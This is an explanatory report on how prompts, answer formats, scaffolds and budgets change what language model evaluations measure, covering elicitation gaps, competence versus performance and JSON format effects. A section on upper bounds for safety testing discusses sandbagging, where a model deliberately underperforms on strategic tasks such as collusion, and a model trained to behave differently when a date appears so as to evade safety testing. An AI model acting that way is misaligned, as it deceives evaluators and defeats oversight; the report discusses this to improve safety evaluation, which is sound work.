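# How prompted and open-ended elicitation change what language model evaluations measure

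## What an evaluation measures and what elicitation is

An evaluation of a language model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers run evaluations to compare models, and governments run them to judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. The score reflects the instructions, tools and limits the tester set, as well as the scoring rule, and changing any of these may change it, sometimes a great deal. People still usually quote the result as a fact about the model alone, such as that it scores 60% or cannot do the work. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does, after the model's main training, to get the model to show an ability or a behaviour.

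### One question put in four ways

Suppose a web shop has been losing orders since four changes to its code went live on Tuesday. One of the changes caused the problem, and a tester wants to know whether a model can identify it.

The easiest test to run describes the fault, lists the changes as A to D and ends with "Reply with one letter only." The text the model receives is the prompt. It often follows a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that applies to the whole conversation. The test is a forced choice because the model must pick one of the listed options. A short program can score it by finding a letter in the reply and comparing it with the key. Finding the letter is called answer extraction, and it can be crude. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) took the first text that fitted the required format, so a reply of "probably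 375 and 376" to an arithmetic problem counted as 375.

The tester could instead drop the list and ask for a written explanation. A program can't grade a paragraph by matching it against a key, so a person grades it, or another language model does so with a rubric, a set of criteria for each mark. Model judges also make mistakes. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a model judge against human grades on a sample of replies.

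The model may instead get a copy of the shop's server to work on. Software around the model, called a scaffold, sends it the task, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, a cap on how much text it may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one set of experiments, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, allowed its agents 500,000 tokens per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. Its simplest scaffold offered two tools, a command line and the programming language Python.

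Last, the tester could hand over the server with a broad assignment: "Customers are complaining about the shop. Please deal with it." The prompt doesn't include a list of changes or suggest a method. The model might repair the fault, undo all four changes, or write a report and leave the decision to someone else. A grader would have to decide which of these count as success.

These tests can give different results for the same model. A model that names the right change from a description may struggle with a command line. Another that would never have guessed the change can find it in the loop by undoing the changes one at a time. On the one-letter version, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The protocol is the whole set of conditions (instructions, answer format, scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts, scoring rule), and a score describes a model under a particular protocol.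 Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do, with no account of how the testers elicited it, is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### Capability, propensity and compliance

A capability is what a model can do under some feasible protocol. A propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Compliance is following the prompt's instructions as worded, including any about the form of the answer.

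*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe only performance and have to infer competence from it. A success that isn't due to luck or cheating shows that the model could do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it could not. *Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations to start from a clear definition of capability, lists sources of uncertainty that generative models introduce: small changes in the input, the surrounding context, and the strategy for using computation when the model answers.

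The difference between capability and propensity has a mathematical form in the work of Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For capability they start from a standard model in the theory of educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

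P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that likes red and must take whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red makes it take the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so a failure comes from the model's inclination. When the researchers pushed models from six families towards one pole or the other of such tendencies, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

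Compliance can also improve without a matching gain in capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out how much more training computation a developer would need to match the gain from a given technique. One case was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on selected data) to follow instructions. The fine-tuning improved results on instruction-following tests by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training computation would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

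A single transcript can fit all three readings. Suppose the prompt in the agent loop is "Work out how to get the shop taking orders again." The model reads the logs, identifies the faulty change, describes how one might undo it, and stops with most of its budget unused. The scoring program places a test order, the order fails, and the run counts as a failure. The model may have been unable to make the repair (capability). It may have been able to, but tends to hand work back to the human, as suits a chat assistant (propensity). Or it may have followed the prompt literally, since working out how to make a repair does not include making it (compliance). Another run might help distinguish these explanations. If the tester adds "make the repair yourself" and the shop starts taking orders, inability did not cause the first failure. If the shop still can't take orders, inability becomes more likely,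 though a strong habit of handing work back would produce the same log.

Guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, formatting errors and the "laziness" of describing a task instead of doing it, can be fixed on any task with a little training or a better scaffold. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because fixing them on one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. The guidelines let an evaluator either repair a spurious failure and rerun the task or count the run as a success. This rule is generous, and METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. The rule also makes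 sense only for measuring capability, since a study of propensity would need to record behavior such as laziness.

### Detailed instructions and free answers

The term "open-ended" often conflates how much the instructions specify with how freely the model may respond or act. The two vary independently. A tester could write two pages about the shop's software, the format of its logs and the marks of a good diagnosis, and still let the model answer in any form. A tester could also ask only "Cause? A, B, C or D", which gives almost no instructions but limits the model to four answers.

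In this report, strict prompting means instructions that fix the task, the permitted answers or the form of the reply. An open-ended setting is one in which the model chooses the form of its reply or its course of action. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly defines an open-ended evaluation as one with many possible correct responses, however long the prompt. Limits on the model's freedom need not appear in the prompt. A small token budget or a missing tool narrows what an agent can try, and a scoring program that reads only the first capital letter of a reply treats a full paragraph as a forced choice.

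The one-letter question and the broad assignment therefore differ in both respects, and the broad assignment also adds tools and a longer budget. If their scores differ, nobody can tell which of these differences is responsible.

### The techniques, and how they came to matter for safety

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques and includes a checklist for running such experiments. An evaluator can prompt the model to plan or to break a task into parts; give it tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access; generate several answers and choose the best; embed the model in an agent scaffold; or have several copies of the model criticise one another or debate. The list omits fine-tuning, but METR includes it because anyone who steals a model, or downloads one with public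 weights, can fine-tune it too.

Elicitation sometimes aims to show a model's typical performance rather than its best. A company choosing a model for customer service wants to know how the model performs in ordinary use, and results from unusually elaborate prompting would mislead it.

Much of this work began with changes to the wording of prompts. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before each new question (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the largest models' scores compared with examples that gave only the answers, without any retraining. Scores barely changed when the prompt led the model to produce a row of dots before its answer, or to give its reasoning after the answer, so neither extra text nor a reminder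 of relevant facts was enough to produce the gain. Small models did not improve, and the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical. Four months later, Kojima and colleagues left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which raised one model's accuracy on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

This complicated safety testing before release, because a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill in March may pass it in June after a user finds a better prompt. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated the size of such gains in December 2023. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. AISI cites the same range of five to twenty times.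 Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a technique often helps in only one domain, whereas more training tends to help everywhere. Still, they suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of measured ability below the one thought dangerous.

METR's March 2024 guidelines gave a further reason to elicit actively. A developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability, and serious elicitation makes this harder to do.

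### The elicitation gap

The size of a possible underestimate has a name, the elicitation gap. It is the score under the best protocol tried minus the score under the reference protocol, for the same model and the same tasks:

gap = max S(p) − S(p₀)

where S(p) is the score under protocol p, p₀ is the reference, and the maximum runs over every protocol that someone has actually run. That last condition carries most of the difficulty. Kojima and colleagues tested one model on MultiArith in several ways, and the gap grows as one goes down their results.

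| Best protocol tried so far | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone (reference) | 17.7% | 0 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 16.1 points |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 61.0 points |
| Eight examples with the reasoning written out | 93.0% | 75.3 points |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would have correctly reported a gap of 16 points but could not have seen the other 59. Nothing shows that the last row is the maximum, either. The gap that matters for safety extends to the best feasible protocol, which nobody can observe, so a measured gap is at most a lower bound on it. METR likewise says that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

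A model's score also depends on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. But the best scaffolds often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. The gap of roughly 29 points therefore doesn't show whether the model had an ability that the simple scaffold failed to elicit, or whether the elaborate scaffold supplied part of that ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as an open problem, and warns that testers may credit a model with something the protocol taught it during the test.

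The size of an elicitation gap depends as much on the reference it is measured from as on the best protocol. In METR's 2024 experiments, GPT-4 solved 5% of 195 tasks as a raw model and 30% after OpenAI's own fine-tuning, both times in the simplest scaffold. Adding METR's extra tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step raised this to 38%. The gap is therefore 33 points from the raw model but 8 from the version that OpenAI released, and METR could not distinguish those 8 points from chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simplest one, so adding software does not always improve elicitation.

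A reference score can even be an artifact of the prompt's wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues' model scored 12.7% without step-by-step prompting, far below chance, probably because most of its replies were in the wrong form. When they changed only the phrase that asks for the final answer, the score rose to 54.3%. Step-by-step prompting scored 54.8% with the original phrase, a gain of 42 points, and 52.3% with the new one, a loss of two.

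Gaps can also be overestimated when an evaluator tries, say, thirty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, because that result is partly due to luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation, and tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

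## The argument that a score mixes ability with compliance

### Competence and performance

The idea of an elicitation gap rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965) used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and only an ideal speaker, with no lapses of memory or attention, would show the knowledge directly. Someone who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" almost certainly knows that the past tense is "swam".

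Developmental psychologists try to separate what babies know from what they can physically do. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. So experimenters put on a puppet show instead, and babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues for the same care in tests of machines. One example is image classifiers that confidently label patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. The label looks less absurd given that a classifier has to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "some black and white bars". When experimenters put people under the same restriction, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

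A tester can sometimes measure what a language model has learned without asking it a question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can check whether it has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and seeing whether "are" is more probable than "is". The alternative is to ask the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the better score, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. A model that fails when asked may have learned the grammar but lack the separate skill of reporting on it, so Hu and Levy don't treat such a failure as conclusive.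 They tried only three styles of question, without worked examples, and tested no chat models, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current systems.

The linguist Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, thinks the distinction does not apply to language models because their behaviour directly reflects their competence. Katzir also holds that extra time, which lets a person recover from a slip, does not help a model. Later evidence counts against the claim about time. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation as often as the tester allows before it answers. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and chose "glow sticks"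 after more, with the same weights and the same question.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a competence: limits on computation, interference inside the network, and task demands. As an example of interference, a small network trained on modular addition had formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its test results until further training removed them. "Task demand" is a term from child psychology for anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability being tested. Putting arithmetic problems in a story adds a task demand, but using larger numbers does not, because handling them is part of arithmetic.

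Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same items in a more and a less demanding version. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version the model had to produce the coat's price, and in the less demanding version they only compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer and the tempting wrong one. Across four kinds of task, the difference in performance between versions tended to be smaller for larger models, and this trend was significant in three of them. In two of these tasks they also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the difference was larger early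 on. A demanding test therefore tends to exaggerate how far a small model lags behind a large one.

### A formula for the mixture

A simple model puts these pieces together:

score = c·e·f + (1 − c)·g

Here c is the share of items the model can do, and e is the chance that it uses that ability under this protocol. The chance that a right answer is in a form the scorer marks as right is f, and g is the chance of credit on an item the model can't do. Only c is ability, and compliance affects the score through e and f, which both depend on how well the model handles the instructions and the format.

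There is evidence that each of the other terms can vary widely. For e, it comes from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), in which models had to exchange information to complete tasks. When software made all the requests and the models only answered them, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed under 20% of the achievable tasks. When software answered and the models did the requesting and submitting, they completed over 90%. Passing on information takes little skill, so the shortfall seems to reflect a lack of inclination.

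For f, *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) counted the replies that contained any answer a scorer could use. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 398 of 450 replies from Qwen models contained one. The other 52 scored zero, even if the model had worked out the right answer. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, all 450 replies contained a usable answer. g can exceed the rate for blind guessing, because a test may reward something other than the ability it is named for. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite a finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

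In a hypothetical example, model A can do 80% of the items and model B can do 65%, but A's skill depends on writing out its working, so an instruction to reply with only one letter lowers its score a lot.

| Model and protocol (invented) | c | e | f | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one letter only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| B, one letter only | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
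| A, free answer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B, free answer | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.56 |

B scores 20 points higher than A on the first test and 13 points lower on the second. The formula slightly understates A's score because it leaves out the guesses A would make on items it can do but fails to work out. Including such guesses raises A to about 0.61 and B to about 0.73 on the one-letter test, so B still scores higher.

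The reversal occurs only if the format lowers the abler model's score more, which is the opposite of what Hu and Frank usually found, but Jiang and Zhai recorded a real case. They described a queue in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked, yes or no, whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, 81.4%. When they kept the same orderings but replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the new questions, although "no" was correct for half of them. It almost certainly still understood the idea of an order after the wording changed, but Jiang and Zhai warn that results like theirs don't locate the fault inside the model.

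### What follows from a success and from a failure

Since e and f can't exceed 1, the formula puts a floor under c:

c ≥ (score − g) / (1 − g)

This is the ordinary correction for guessing. On the one-letter test, it gives lower bounds of 37% for A and 63% for B. On the free-answer test, the lower bounds are 68% for A and 56% for B. If we take the higher bound for each model, A can do at least 68% of the items and B at least 63%. These two figures come from different tests, so a tester who ran only one would have got a poor estimate for one of the models.

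There is no ceiling to match. To get one, the tester has to show that e·f is at least some value k, larger than g, and then:

c ≤ (score − g) / (k − g)

A tester who assumed that k was 0.9 on the one-letter test would conclude that A can do at most 42% of the items, about half the true share. The score and the arithmetic are correct, but the assumption is wrong because e·f for A is 0.59. Any claim that a model can't do something depends on a similar assumption about elicitation, whether or not it is stated.

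A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because one protocol that works shows that a model can do something, while showing that it can't would require trying every feasible protocol.

Jiang and Zhai reason in the opposite direction because they make a different claim. By competence they mean reliable use of a rule across a whole family of problems, which here covers every queue length and every equivalent wording. A single failure disproves that claim, while success supports it only for the cases tried. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but answered both equivalent wordings correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. Whether a model can ever succeed matters if the concern is that it could plan an attack, but anyone relying on it for drug doses needs to know whether it always succeeds. Even so, a better protocol can remove some of the failures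 Jiang and Zhai found. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 20.6 points when they let it reason at low effort before answering.

The asymmetry between success and failure also needs qualifying on both sides. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who cheats with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves, and conclude that inferences from success can also be wrong. They add that researchers mostly use the distinction to explain away a language model's successes and seldom to excuse its failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. Repeating the test addresses the problem of luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed budget. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the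 higher one, the model solves the problem reliably. Between them, a success may be a lucky guess. Where to put the higher threshold depends on the purpose. For example, an attacker who can easily check each result may need only one success in a thousand attempts.

A failure becomes stronger evidence of a missing ability as the tester rules out other causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because an unstable run, ambiguous wording or a parsing error may have caused it. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), we may still credit a system with an ability after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than a lack of the ability does. Firestone gives two cases in which no better explanation remained. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong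 vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned words and short phrases but never the syntax. Image classifiers of the late 2010s also failed at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

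### Two kinds of upper bound

Safety testers need to know the most a model can do. A developer who wants to release a model has to argue that it can't do some particular harm, or can't do much of it, and that argument depends on the premise about e·f. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates two arguments of this sort, which use the same techniques but rest on different premises.

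Human-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what people could get out of the model by prompting it, building software around it or fine-tuning it. A red team, people whose job is to attack the model, stands in for hostile users. The argument works if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands for, which depends on the labour and skill of each group. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists likely to try, but they don't outmatch everyone who tinkers with open models. They can, however, read whatever those people publish. In the formula, e has to be as high in the test as hostile users could push it, but it need not be close to 1. The argument also assumes that nothing changes after the test. Since techniques improve, the developer has to repeat the test from time to time, and this helps only while the model is secure on the developer's servers and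 the developer can still restrict it.

Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what a model might do if something in deployment brings out behaviour that the test did not, even when nobody is attacking the model. One way to get this limit is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to assist with any request, including harmful ones. This method assumes that the developer has listed the ways the model might underperform, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. The training can remove only habits that show up during it. Reluctance to do harm will probably show up if the developer includes some harmful tasks, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, might not if the model reserves it for a few strategically important tasks.

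Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself depends on other assumptions. A model that underperforms in the test must also underperform on the training examples, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them, picked at random. If the model holds back only on a task about collusion, and that task is not among the five, the training won't correct it. The penalty can also fail. If people write the demonstrations, the model learns to work as people do, which may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is ultimately "a messy empirical question".

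### When elicitation supplies the ability

A tester who tries hard to raise e may raise c or g instead, and then credit the model with an ability that came from the test. For example, if the prompt for the broken web shop lists four code changes as answer options, it reveals that a code change is to blame, and a model can find the answer by ruling out three of them, even if it could not diagnose the fault itself. Fine-tuning can supply far more. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade safety testing by behaving differently when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success after such training would reveal little about what the model could do before. The developer can make this error less likely by reducing the overlap between the training tasks and the test tasks, but that also makes it easier for a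 model to hold back only on the test tasks.

Worked examples are harder to judge because they may teach the model something. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over nested sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. People had done better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Even if the examples taught the models something, that is no reason to discount only the models' scores, since the people had been trained too.

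*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. One clue to whether an ability was latent is how much information the intervention could have carried. The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic. A few fine-tuning examples can stop a model from refusing, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, but they could hardly teach it organic chemistry. Another clue is whether the gain carries over to new material. When Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned models on correct answers to their ordering problems, little of the improvement transferred to held-out problems. Gains from reinforcement learning transferred better.

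A more direct check is to give the model false hints as well as correct ones. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false answers to those steps. If correct answers produce a large gain, the difficulty lay in the earlier steps. If false answers lower the score below the unaided level, the model is following the answers it was given. For the web shop, an evaluator would give the model a correct reading of the server's logs in one run and a false reading in another.

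How much over-elicitation matters depends on which bound the developer wants. For human-bounding, it does no harm if hostile users could supply the same examples or training, since the danger is the same whether the ability was latent or taught. For generalization-bounding, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In most safety work, such a false alarm is less harmful than missing a real danger, but a developer who shelves a harmless model because of one still loses a lot.

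### The case for strict prompts

If every developer wrote its own prompts, a difference between two models could come from how diligently each developer wrote them. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". They treat a language model as its core function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count everything around that function, including hidden prompts, the sampling method and most scaffolds, as background conditions, which testers have to fix before they can compare models in a standard way. A strict prompt fixes many of these conditions.

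Identical wording does not guarantee an equal test, though. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell a plausible sentence ("The nanny tutored the boy") from its reverse. The probabilities assigned by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, an open model, favoured the plausible sentence in 73% of pairs. With four different prompts, the same model scored 84%, 61%, 50% and 46%, where chance was 25% for the last and 50% for the others. The prompt that produced 84% left two other models, Falcon and MPT, at chance, although their probabilities were right in 74% and 71% of the same pairs. A ranking based on that prompt would have put Mistral far ahead of two models with about the same knowledge. Firestone makes a similar point about animals: researchers who study how different species learn from rewards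 give rats water and human adults money, because giving both dollars would not make the comparison fair. Testers could equalise the effort they put into finding a good prompt for each model, rather than the wording, but effort is much harder to standardise.

Strict formats also reduce scoring error, by keeping f close to 1 and leaving a grader almost nothing to interpret. They can also help with e. In Hu and Frank's experiments, choosing among fixed answers was the less demanding version of the task, and weak models did relatively better on it. This result supports listing the options more than it supports adding "Reply with one letter only", because Hu and Frank read the choice from the model's probabilities and never told the model what form its answer should take.

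Finally, following instructions is itself a useful ability. Suppose a company's software sorts customers' messages by a one-letter code that a model supplies. The software reads only the first character of the model's reply, so it can't use an answer written as a paragraph. Harding and Sharadin use the psychologists' term ecological validity for how closely a test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. By that standard, the one-letter test is the right one for this company, and the company should buy B even though A can do more of the items.

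## Experiments on instructions and answer formats in tests of ability

A tester can measure how much a strict prompt lowers scores by changing only the wording or the required answer format, keeping the same model and questions, and comparing the results. In the formula c·e·f + (1 − c)·g, such a change can lower f, because the scorer misses right answers in an unexpected form. It can also lower e, the chance that the model uses an ability it has, because the format may leave the model less room to work the problem out, or the model may follow an instruction that conflicts with giving the right answer. Testers can distinguish these three causes by using different comparisons, but not from the score alone.

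| Cause of the lower score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Less room to reason | Require the same final format but let the model work freely first, or keep the prompt and raise the token limit |
| Right answer lost in scoring | Keep the replies and score them by another method, or read the choice from the model's probabilities |
| Obedience to a conflicting instruction | Remove that one instruction and leave the rest alone, or change it so that obeying requires a different answer |

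### JSON and the room to reason

Much of this research concerns JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A schema specifies which fields the reply must have. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary replies with replies in JSON and two similar formats, using five models and nine variants of each prompt. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text, 74.7% when the prompt asked only for JSON, and 49.3% when it also gave a schema. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 75.1%, 64.7% and 48.9% in the same three conditions. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% in all three.

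Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words with the setting that forces valid JSON on, every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. The format could help on tasks that needed less reasoning. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases when it replied in JSON.

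Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed these results on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent re-check, concluded that Kurt had shown that most of the loss for Llama 3 came from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers, but it still found that structured output can lower performance. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that guarantees output in a given schema. The gap between plain text and JSON on GSM8K shrank from 7.6 points to 2.9, and on the last-letter task the schema scored 3 points higher than plain text. A good part of the original loss therefore came from badly designed formats.

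*The Format Tax* (2026), by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, tests ten newer models with four formats on mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. It separates the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from that of constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. In the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Better decoding software could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

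To test whether the models lacked room to reason, Lee and colleagues had each model answer freely, with no mention of a format, and then asked it in a second call to put that answer into the format. Compared with asking for the formatted answer directly, this did significantly better in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worse in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Both methods ended in the same format as the direct version, so the models could produce that format without losing accuracy as long as they reasoned first.

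Asking for a format did not lower the average scores of three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano), and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved on the logic puzzles. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Four closed models are too few to conclude that current models in general are safe from format effects, and the open models had at most 32 billion parameters.

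In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) got a very different result for one of the same models. On 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short request to think step by step and 52.5% with a long JSON schema. It scored 80.7% with a control prompt that asked for the same analysis at similar length but in ordinary prose. Longer and more detailed instructions therefore explain only 8 of the 36 points lost with the JSON schema.

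Most of the remaining loss came from a token limit. Haiku's JSON replies were long, and 49% of them hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When the scoring program couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the text, so it could record an answer even for an unfinished reply. This is probably why the paper reports no parsing failures. With the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. In a separate run, a small schema with one field for reasoning did not lower its score. Lee and colleagues used schemas of about that size, which may be why they saw no loss.

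GPT-4o mini never hit the cap, yet its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and raising the cap hardly helped. Letting it reason in prose before filling in the schema recovered 87% of the loss. Scores fell even further with formats that left no room for reasoning. GPT-4o dropped from 56.3% to 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field. GPT-4o mini scored 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, compared with 60% in free text. The instruction "Reply with one letter only" also leaves no room for reasoning, unless the model reasons in a scratchpad first.

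Fan also claims that strong models lose little accuracy when they must answer in a set format, but the evidence for this is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, but two later reruns of the long schema gave 60% and 63%, after an earlier batch had given 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, which is possible, but a loss caused by the format would produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on 133 competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

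The answer format can change a model's reply even when the question requires no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports a test with requests such as "Name a tree", where any tree will do. When the prompt asked for a data format instead of prose, the models gave the most common answer more often. Average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell slightly, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, and only six of the 44 models showed a clear shift individually.

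### One small constraint

A small restriction on wording or format can make a model write much less, even when the prompt allows a long answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They repeated each request with one of eight small bans added, on certain punctuation marks, on lists, or on common words such as "the". The models followed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but their answers were much shorter. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

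GPT-4o judged the two answers side by side, rating how thoroughly each covered the topic. The ratings fell for all seven models, including by 17% for Mistral 7B, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31% for GPT-4o mini, 35% for Llama 3.3 70B and 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models did not always have smaller drops, since ratings fell more for Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 8B.

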